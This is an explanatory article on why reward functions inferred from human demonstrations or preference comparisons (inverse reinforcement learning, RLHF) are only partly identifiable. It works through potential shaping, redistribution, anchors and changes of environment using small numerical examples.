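# Identifiability problems in inferring human values from reward or preference data

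## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what people do, or which of two options they choose, to what they care about. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually represent these values as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers need such a rule for reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training AI systems, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high reward. The reward is easy to specify in chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but hard for most of what people want done. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats a complaint that Paul Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on the reward that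 would "train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg." Engineers therefore try to learn the reward from what people do or choose.

Inferring values from behaviour raises the questions of which values the data determine and whose values they are. Several incompatible reward functions may fit the same behaviour, and recording more of that behaviour may not help anyone choose between them. The people who supply the data are often not the people who decide what to train for, and those who end up living with the system may belong to neither group.

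### A walk home

Maya, a hypothetical commuter, walks home from the office each evening, either through a park or along a main road. Researchers model a problem like hers as a Markov decision process. The *states* are the situations she can be in (office, park, road, home). The *actions* are what she can do in each state, so at the office she can turn towards the park or towards the road. The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. Maya's transitions are certain, because turning towards the park always takes her there. Transitions can also be uncertain, as for a driver who picks the motorway and may or may not meet a jam.

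Now give Maya a reward function: 2 for entering the park, 0 for the road, 10 for reaching home. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers usually write as γ, shrinks rewards that come later. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a course of events after this shrinking:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the park route has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the road route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, so Maya's is to take the park route every evening.

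Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees the policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and tries to infer the reward.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The data for IRL are demonstrations, which are records of states and actions without rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives common examples: workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a much larger version of Maya's walk. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes based on this function improved overall route quality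 by 16 to 24%.

Demonstrations are only available when someone is able to give them. Few people can write the ideal answer to an arbitrary question, but many can pick the better of two answers. Preference learning uses these comparisons and is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and many language models since.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Then they show annotators prompts, each with two machine-written answers, and ask them to mark the one they prefer. The developers fit a *reward model* to these labels. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and it is often a language model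 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They adjust the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of their difference in reward.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. In the standard pipeline, annotators no longer judge the answers at this stage, and the reward model scores them instead. Developers adjust the language model to raise these scores, after subtracting a penalty that grows as its answers become statistically unlike those of the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, training can drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference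 optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same kind of label.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking recent sources. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

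The preferred answer was correct and longer, and it included a caution, so the label doesn't show which of these the rater valued. A reward for truth, length, or hedging would fit it. In this case, collecting more varied comparisons, including short true answers against long false ones, would distinguish these possible rewards.

### What more data can't fix

Other gaps remain however long the observer collects data. In Maya's case, suppose the observer sees only her choice at the office. Here are two reward functions she might have.

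| | Park | Road | Home | Return by park | Return by road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya likes trees | 2 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Maya hates traffic | 0 | −2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

She goes through the park in both rows, and her behaviour would still be the same in both if she were less consistent. Suppose that the probability of choosing a route is a logistic function of the difference in return. The difference is 2 in both rows, so she takes the park on about 88% of evenings in each.

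An observer who watches for 25 evenings will estimate that percentage with a standard error of about six points, which falls to about a third of a point after 10,000 evenings. This is *estimation error*, and more data reduces it. But even 10,000 evenings provide no evidence on whether Maya likes trees or hates traffic, because the observer can estimate only the difference in value between the routes, not the separate values she places on trees and traffic.

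A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. It is *partially identifiable* if those data only narrow it to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalises this. Let f be the function that maps a reward function to the data it would produce, and let R\* be the true reward. The learner observes f(R\*). With unlimited data, a reasonable method converges to a reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*), but it could be any such R′. The set of all such R′ is the ambiguity of that kind of data. For Maya, f gives 88% for both rows of the table.

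A cleverer algorithm would not get round this. If two rewards give the data exactly the same distribution, no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart. Kang stresses that this is a failure of the model, not of any particular estimator. Maya's case is not unusual. In a problem with ten states and two actions in each, a reward for every pair of state and action is twenty numbers, but a policy has only ten free ones, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to one. Rawat and Rust do a similar count for economic models, where the shortfall is even bigger because the observer may also be unsure of the person's discount factor and beliefs about the transitions. One well-understood part of this ambiguity is potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves optimal behaviour the same.

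A different kind of data, or an assumption, does help. Suppose the council opens a canal path with neither trees nor traffic, and the observer assumes that it gives Maya zero reward under either explanation. If she likes trees, she'll still choose the park over the canal 88% of the time. If she hates traffic, the park and the canal give her equal reward, and she'll split her evenings between them. The new path distinguishes the two explanations only because the observer has assumed its value to her. If that value were also unknown, the path would add one unknown along with one observed number.

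An observer's assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences can also be false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from the ambiguity described so far. If Maya takes the park out of habit and would enjoy the road more, an observer who assumes that she tends to choose what she likes will wrongly infer that she prefers the park, and will grow more confident with every evening of data.

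Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. An app that only has to choose between the park and the road for Maya can use either row of the table. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that a learner often doesn't need the unique reward, as long as every candidate leads to the same result in the intended application.

### Economists first, then computer scientists

Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences, an approach they call revealed preference. In 1973 Daniel McFadden published work on random utility models, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility, but the observer can't see part of that utility, so the choices look partly random. In 1987 John Rust extended the idea to choices whose consequences unfold over time and applied it to the replacement of bus engines. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice.

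One reason to recover preferences, rather than simply summarise behaviour, is to predict what people would do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, with little variation, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to compute behaviour under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. In their model, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Predictions like this depend on recovering the preferences correctly, which is why economists have worried about identification for decades.

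Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) posed the inverse problem in computer science. According to an introduction on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI readership, his reasons included that the rewards of humans and animals cannot be observed directly, and that a machine learning a task by watching someone may do better if it first works out what that person wants. The extended abstract drew on economics, citing both Rust and the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent.

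Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, an identification problem they called degeneracy. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy, and the degeneracy remains even then, so it is not caused by estimation error. To choose among the reward functions, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They presented this as a natural heuristic, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's real reward has that property.

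One response was to stop trying to recover the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but acknowledged that it may never recover that reward. This is good enough for someone who wants a helicopter to fly well, but not for someone who wants to know what the pilot values. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the divide as one between an inference culture, focused on understanding the world, and a control culture, focused on acting in it.

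Kang nonetheless proves that the standard economic model and the "maximum entropy" version of IRL give identical choice probabilities when their scales match. Economists attribute Maya's occasional evening walk on the road to circumstances that she knows about and the observer doesn't, while in the IRL model it comes from a bonus for varying her behaviour. Because the probabilities are identical, no record of her walks could show which explanation is right.

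Learning from comparisons came later. Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and Christiano and colleagues in 2017 were among those who asked people to compare whole courses of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say that nobody before them had formally worked out how much ambiguity such comparisons leave. If so, InstructGPT was trained and in use before anyone had published a theory of what its labels could determine.

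### The people involved, and the machine

The discussion so far has treated "the person" as one person. That is reasonable for Maya and for the setting that Amin, Jiang and Singh study, where an agent acts on behalf of a human through a series of tasks and receives a demonstration from that same human each time it gets something wrong. But in most deployed systems, "the person" can refer to at least four different parties.

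Researchers may try to infer the values of the people they observe or ask, such as travellers in the Google Maps data or annotators in RLHF, but the data may not express those people's values at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the labels depend on which annotators are included, but it doesn't prove that those removed had no real views.

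The designer is the person or organisation that chooses the *outer objective*, the reward or loss used in training. The designer decides whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers, so a good deal of the designer's judgement enters the process before any annotator answers a question.

A system may serve or affect people whose behaviour it did not learn from. A route planner trained on drivers' trips may later advise a cyclist, and it may send traffic down a street whose residents contributed no trips to the data. Even if the trips identified the drivers' reward perfectly, we could not tell from them whether it is also a good reward for the cyclist or the residents.

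A designer may have good reason to train a system on a reward that nobody holds as a value. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* distinguishes the designer's objective from the reward given to the agent. It reports experiments on agents with limits such as a short planning horizon, in which a well-chosen reward made up for some of the performance lost to those limits. One cannot tell what goals a system has after training, if any, by reading its reward function.

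## What does rational behaviour reveal about a reward function?

Suppose an observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of a person's decision problem, but not the reward function. She also knows exactly what the person's policy is in every state, and how the person gets from a reward function to a policy, either by always taking the best action or by making random errors of a known kind. Nobody knows this much about a real person, whose irrationality is not of a known kind. The case is still useful because any ambiguity that remains can't be caused by too little data or a wrong model of how the person makes decisions.

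Rational behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. Suppose a task never ends and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under every policy, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer sees. The same is true for any other constant reward, such as zero.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, and a₁ is the action that the policy takes, the condition for every other action a is

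(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the transition probabilities under a₁ and a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state if the agent follows the policy. The condition therefore holds when a₁ leads to states whose expected return is, on average, at least as high as that of the states a leads to. If the reward is constant, every state has the same expected return, so the whole expression is zero and the condition holds for any policy.

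The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, calls solutions of this sort "just silly". That's fair, and mild assumptions are enough to rule them out. Skalse and colleagues note that the zero reward fits every policy only if actions that the agent never takes might be as good as those it does take. An observer who assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes can reject a constant reward once she finds an action that the agent never takes. If the agent makes random errors, a constant reward predicts an even split between the options, which doesn't match Maya's 88%. But Maya's 88% doesn't help with trees and traffic, which are both reasonable things to care about.

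### Sorting rewards into groups

The function f maps a reward to the data it would produce. Skalse and colleagues group two rewards together when f gives the same output for both, and they call the resulting division of all possible rewards the *invariance partition* of f.

We can describe the intended use of a reward in the same way. Let g be the function that turns a reward into what someone needs from it, such as a recommended route. Like f, g divides the rewards into groups, and two rewards in the same group serve the purpose equally well. The data are sufficient if every group of f fits inside a group of g, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Maya's choices at the office are therefore sufficient for an app that recommends her route. They are insufficient for a council that wants to know whether traffic bothers her, because the council's g puts liking trees and hating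 traffic in different groups.

If one can compute data source g from the output of data source f, then g leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as f does. If each of two data sources distinguishes some rewards that the other does not, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Discouragingly, Skalse and colleagues observe that most of the data sources they studied have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed.

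Researchers describe a group of reward functions by the changes that turn one member into another, because listing every member would be hopeless. A policy determines the reward "up to" a set of changes if those changes, and no others, leave the policy the same.

### Potential shaping

The best known of these changes is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and call it the state's potential. Then replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

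R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Maya's two explanations differ in exactly this way. If the office has a potential of 2 and every other place has a potential of 0, her reward for entering the park falls from 2 to 0, her reward for the road falls from 0 to −2, and her reward for reaching home stays at 10. This turns the explanation that she likes trees into the explanation that she hates traffic.

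To see why behaviour never changes, add up the extra terms along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). So every course of events that starts in s₀ gains or loses the same amount. The agent can't choose where it starts, and its ranking of everything it can choose is what it was before. (States where the task ends must have potential 0, because otherwise a leftover term would act as a bonus or a fine for finishing there.)

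A problem with two states, A and B, shows how different the rewards can look. In either state, the agent can stay or switch. The reward is 1 for entering B or staying there and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.5. We then apply the potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4.

| Move | Original reward | 0.5 × Φ(next) − Φ(current) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A→B | 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
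| B→B | 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| B→A | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

Under the original reward, the best plan is to get to B and stay there. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Switching from A to B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while waiting a step in A before switching is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Leaving B and then acting optimally is also worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Under the new reward, staying in B for ever is worth −2. Leaving gives a reward of −4 and takes the agent to A, where its best action is to switch straight back, which is worth 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. Leaving is therefore worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3, which is worse than staying. In A, switching is worth 2 and waiting a step is worth 1, as before. The best plan is still to get to B and stay there, and in both states the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the other under either reward.

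Someone who read only the right-hand column would probably conclude that the agent dislikes B, since staying there scores below zero and staying in A carries no penalty. A person could have these rewards if B were a job with a signing bonus, unpleasant work and a heavy penalty for quitting. She takes the job and never leaves, just like someone who enjoys the work. The two behave identically, but the value of being in B is −2 for her and 2 for the person who enjoys the work.

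### Redistribution over successor states

When an action's outcome is random, the rewards for its possible outcomes can also change without affecting rational behaviour, provided their average stays the same. Suppose a driver takes the motorway every morning and meets a jam on half of the days. A clear run might give her a reward of 6 and a jam −2, or the reverse. The average is 2 either way, and only the average affects her decision because she must choose before she knows whether there is a jam. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves this average *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next, or successor, state. It also allows any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen.

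This part of the ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes from the start that reward depends only on the state and the action, because there is then no reward to redistribute between outcomes. Skalse and Abate point out that it was overlooked in earlier analyses because they relied on assumptions of this kind. The simplification is harmless while the chance of a jam stays at 50%, but if a new road layout changed that chance, the two drivers would behave differently.

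### Perfect agents reveal less than noisy ones

Whether these are the only possible changes depends on how the person chooses. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A perfectly rational agent takes an action with the highest Q. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β > 0 measures how reliably it chooses better actions. It chooses almost at random when β is near zero and almost perfectly when β is large. In the two-state problem, the better action's Q is higher by 1, so at β = 1 the agent moves to B, or stays there, about 73% of the time.

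The other noisy model common in IRL is the maximum-entropy one, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for being unpredictable. A maximum-entropy agent takes its own future randomness into account, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent makes errors but values its options as if it would make none later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if the traveller catches every one. The route with connections may be optimal, but someone who knows she makes mistakes might sensibly take the direct train. The entropy bonus captures some of that caution. In the two-state problem, both models happen to give 73%.

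Skalse and colleagues prove the following about what an observer can work out, in a fixed environment, from each kind of object.

| The observer knows | Changes to the reward that she cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the values Q(s, a) | S′-redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy, with β known | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

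*Optimality-preserving transformations* are a much larger family, which contains the other changes in the table as special cases. A new reward R₂ belongs to it if one can find a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action under the old reward. The inequality doubles as a recipe. Pick any value Ψ for each state. Give the optimal actions just enough reward to make them worth that value, and give all the other actions less, by as much or as little as you like. In the two-state problem we can set Ψ to 0 in both states, pay 0 for every move that ends in B, and pay either −0.01 or −1,000 for every move that ends in A. A perfect agent behaves identically in both cases.

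A perfectly rational agent chooses B whenever B has the higher reward, whether the margin is 0.01 or 1,000, so its choices don't reveal how much it prefers B. A noisy agent's choices do, because it makes fewer errors as the margin grows. When β, which sets how strongly rewards affect its choices, is 1, the agent chooses B barely more than half the time at a margin of 0.01 and practically always at a margin of 1,000. However, an observer can estimate the margin only as accurately as they know β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the choices alone reveal only the product of β and the margin.

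The result for optimal policies also depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it may ignore some of its best actions, the zero reward is again a possible explanation of its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also have to exclude the unusual case in which an agent that is indifferent between two actions encodes its entire reward function in the decimal places of the probability with which it picks one of them.

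All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer who can only watch the agent knows less, and possibly much less if the agent is perfect. A perfect agent that starts in B stays there forever. Its behaviour would look the same if staying in A gave a reward of 1,000 per step, as long as the penalty for moving from B to A was large enough to keep it in B (2,000 would be enough). A noisy agent eventually takes every action, so given enough time it reveals its policy in every state it can reach.

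### Deriving the ambiguity

For the maximum-entropy model the whole set of compatible rewards fits in one formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking a in s, so that redistribution drops out. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including the bonus for unpredictability, and from here on let Q(s, a) be the value of taking a there and continuing in the same noisy way. Three equations define the agent:

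1. Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]
2. V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))
3. π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

Equation 1 splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Equation 2 is a smoothed maximum over actions. Equation 3 gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s.

By equation 2, the sum in the denominator of equation 3 equals exp(βV(s)). So π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), and taking logarithms gives

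Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s).

Put this into equation 1 and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π, β, γ and the transition probabilities, but she doesn't know V, and the behaviour places no limits on it. Suppose we choose any V and compute r from the formula. Then (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) satisfies equation 1 by construction, and it satisfies equation 2 because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The equations have only one solution for a given reward, so the V we chose is the value function for r, and π is the policy for r.

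Replacing one V with another changes the reward by the difference between them in the current state minus the discounted expected difference in the next state. This is potential shaping again, with Φ equal to the old V minus the new one. The ten numbers missing from the policy in the earlier ten-state example are the values V(s), one for each state. Behaviour within a state shows how its actions compare with one another, but not how good it is to be in that state.

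The result takes much the same form in the most recent work. Kang states that, under fixed transitions and a fixed discount factor, two rewards of this type produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. He credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) derive the formula above, with an arbitrary function of the state in place of V, and prove that it covers exactly the compatible rewards.

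*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from small tables of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. It also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But the paper measures this error by how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights change, so the measure ignores errors in any direction that leaves the fit unchanged. The guarantee therefore covers how quickly a learner finds the group of rewards that contains the true one, but doesn't help the learner pick the true one from that group.

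### Fixing one action's reward

Economists who need a single reward function usually fix part of it in advance. In every state, they choose one action, the *anchor*, and set its reward to a known number, typically zero. The canal path in Maya's case was an anchor. With ten states, the anchors supply the ten missing numbers.

Kang sets out the proof, which is also a method of calculation. At the anchor action the reward is zero, so the formula above reduces to

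V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(anchor|s),

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. No unknown reward is left in this equation, and because γ is below 1 it has exactly one solution. Once V is known, the formula gives every other reward.

In the two-state problem with β = 1, if the economist assumes that any move ending in A has zero reward, the values can be calculated from the agent's behaviour. The agent makes such a move with probability 0.27 in either state, and −log 0.27 is about 1.31. So V(A) = 0.5V(A) + 1.31, which gives V(A) = 2.63, and V(B) is the same. The reward for moving from A to B is then log 0.73 + 2.63 − 0.5 × 2.63, or 1. The reward for staying in B is also 1, so the economist has recovered the reward we started with.

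That worked because the anchor happened to be true. The results below use other assumptions for the same agent, who heads for B or stays there 73% of the time throughout.

| Assumption | A→A | A→B | B→B | B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves ending in A pay 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Switching pays 0 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Every state has value 0 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

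If the reward for staying is zero, the agent gets nothing from being in B, but it likes arriving there and hates leaving. If the reward for switching is zero, it suffers in A and is content in B. In the last row, V is 0 everywhere and the rewards are the logarithms of the choice probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this reward in their proofs because it is convenient, but it is not a plausible description of what someone wants.

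Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction". He is right that some reward with the chosen anchor will fit any choice probabilities the agent has, as long as none is zero. But "normalization" understates how much the assumption matters to anyone who wants to know what a person values. A single unknown constant would matter no more than the choice between Celsius and Kelvin, but here each state has its own zero point, so the choice of anchor determines how rewards in A compare with rewards in B.

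Outside evidence sometimes supports the choice of anchor. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model includes its payoff, the cost of a new engine, from the start. A bus company can look up roughly what an engine costs, but there is no similar record of what the canal path is worth to Maya.

The recovered rewards also depend on the discount factor, which this kind of behaviour doesn't determine either. An economist who assumes zero reward for staying but uses γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5 will recover rewards of 10 and −10 for switching, rather than the table's 2 and −2, and will fit the behaviour just as well.

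Other methods use a mathematical criterion to choose one of the compatible rewards. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to pick a "canonical" reward, which they describe as selecting a representative, since the other rewards remain compatible with the observed behaviour. This gives researchers a definite target to estimate, but like Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins, it provides no evidence about the person's own reward.

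Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2017, tries to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from an imitator's. The classifier's score has one part meant to be the reward, which depends only on the state, and another meant to be the potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the total score is log π(a|s), which the observer could have computed directly from the policy. The split into reward and potential is unique only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

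If reward is assumed to depend only on the current state, the two-state problem has just one solution, up to a constant, in which the reward is 2 higher in B than in A. Behaviour can also contradict this assumption, whereas an anchor is compatible with any pair of choice probabilities. Under any reward that depends only on the current state, the agent must be equally likely to head for B from either state, because its options differ only in where it ends up. An observer who saw it head for B 73% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B could therefore reject every such reward.

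## When does the remaining ambiguity change what a system does?

Two reward functions can differ on what a person likes and still lead a system to do the same thing. Skalse and colleagues use f(R) for the data that a reward function R gives and g(R) for the result of using R as intended. The ambiguity is harmless when reward functions that give the same data also give the same result, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The learner can then use any reward function that fits the data. Whether this condition holds depends on where the system will act and on how far ahead and how well it will plan.

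### Acting where the data came from

The easiest case is a system that looks for the best policy in the same environment the person acts in. Demonstrations are then enough to identify that policy, whether the person is perfectly rational, Boltzmann-rational or a maximum-entropy agent. Skalse and colleagues found that most other kinds of data are enough too. Error-free comparisons are an exception. They rank outcomes but don't show how far apart they are, so they can't always determine which gambles are worth taking.

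Training often stops short of the best policy. In the two-state problem, a perfect agent's behaviour is equally consistent with a reward of −0.01 or −1,000 for every move that ends in A. Suppose a designer must choose between a cheap controller that slips into A on one step in a hundred and an expensive one that never does. The slips reduce the average reward per step by 0.0001 in the first case and by 10 in the second, so the designer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the expensive controller is worth the money.

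This problem does not arise when the data come from a noisy agent and the observer knows β. The rewards compatible with the data then differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, so they all rank policies in the same order.

### Planning further ahead

Potential shaping is harmless only for the discount factor used to construct it. The person in the two-state problem has γ = 0.5, and her behaviour fits both the original reward (1 for every move that ends in B) and the shaped one (3 for entering B, −1 for staying there, −4 for leaving). An adviser might sensibly plan further ahead than she does, say with γ = 0.9. Here are the returns from three plans that start in A.

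| Plan | Original, γ = 0.5 | Shaped, γ = 0.5 | Original, γ = 0.9 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 2 | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Keep switching | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.26 | −3.16 |

With γ = 0.5 the two rewards give identical returns. With γ = 0.9 the shaping terms no longer cancel, so the agent goes to B under the original reward but stays in A under the shaped one. Arriving in B adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the reward, and the next step subtracts 4, which the adviser discounts to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The net effect is −1.6 per arrival, so the shaped reward works like a reward of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for every move that ends in B. Under the shaped reward, the best plan changes from going to B to staying in A once γ passes 0.75.

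This makes sense if B is the job with the signing bonus and the unpleasant work. An impatient person takes it for the bonus, while a more patient person with the same reward function turns it down. But if she enjoys the work, a patient adviser should tell her to take it.

### Acting somewhere new

A change in the transitions can be just as harmful. Suppose Maya likes trees, so she gets a reward of 2 for entering the park and 10 for reaching home. An observer could explain her choices equally well with a reward of 11 for turning into the park, 9 for turning onto the road and nothing for getting home. This is potential shaping again, and it moves the value of getting home into the first step. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) argues that many IRL methods tacitly treat the person as short-sighted in this way.

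One evening the warden locks the park's far gate, so anyone who goes in is stuck there. The park is now worth 2 to Maya, and the road is still worth 9. A route planner that uses the second reward still scores the park at 11 and the road at 9, so it sends her into the park.

This is consistent with the result that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour under any transitions, because that result holds only if the shaping covers every transition, including ones that have never happened. Complete shaping would subtract 1 from Maya's reward for each further step in the park (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1), which would bring the 11 back down to 2. But nobody has ever been stuck in the park, so there are no data from which to learn this penalty, and a learner that leaves it at zero will be wrong.

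Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result for rewards that may depend on the successor state. For any choice of numbers, one for each state-action pair, redistribution can produce a reward that is compatible with the data and whose expected value under the new transitions equals the chosen number wherever those transitions differ from the old ones.

For example, the driver who meets a jam on half of her mornings gets an average reward of 2 for taking the motorway. A reward of 1,249.5 for a clear run and −1,245.5 for a jam has that average, and so does a reward of −1,250.5 for a clear run and 1,254.5 for a jam. If a new road layout cuts the chance of a jam to 10%, the average becomes 1,000 under the first reward and −1,000 under the second. The theorem applies to any data computable from the values Q(s, a), including every policy discussed so far.

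This worst-case result shows that absurd rewards fit the data, not that a learner would choose one. A method biased towards small numbers would never choose 1,249.5. But the driver's behaviour gives no reason to trust that bias, which would then determine what the system does on the new road.

The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the successor state. An observer can assume that it doesn't, but that may mean the driver gets the same reward with or without a jam, which is hard to believe. If the observer instead treats "in a jam" and "on a clear road" as separate states with their own rewards, the ambiguity returns as potential shaping. Adding 5 to the reward in one state and subtracting 5 in the other makes no difference while the two are equally likely, but matters a good deal once they aren't.

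A pattern fitted to past decisions may not survive a change of policy. Economists call this version of the problem the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason for wanting the specific reward, not just one that fits. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make the same point about tolls and road closures in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice. They found only limited evidence on real interventions and on transfer from one transport network to another.

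### Watching the same agent in several environments

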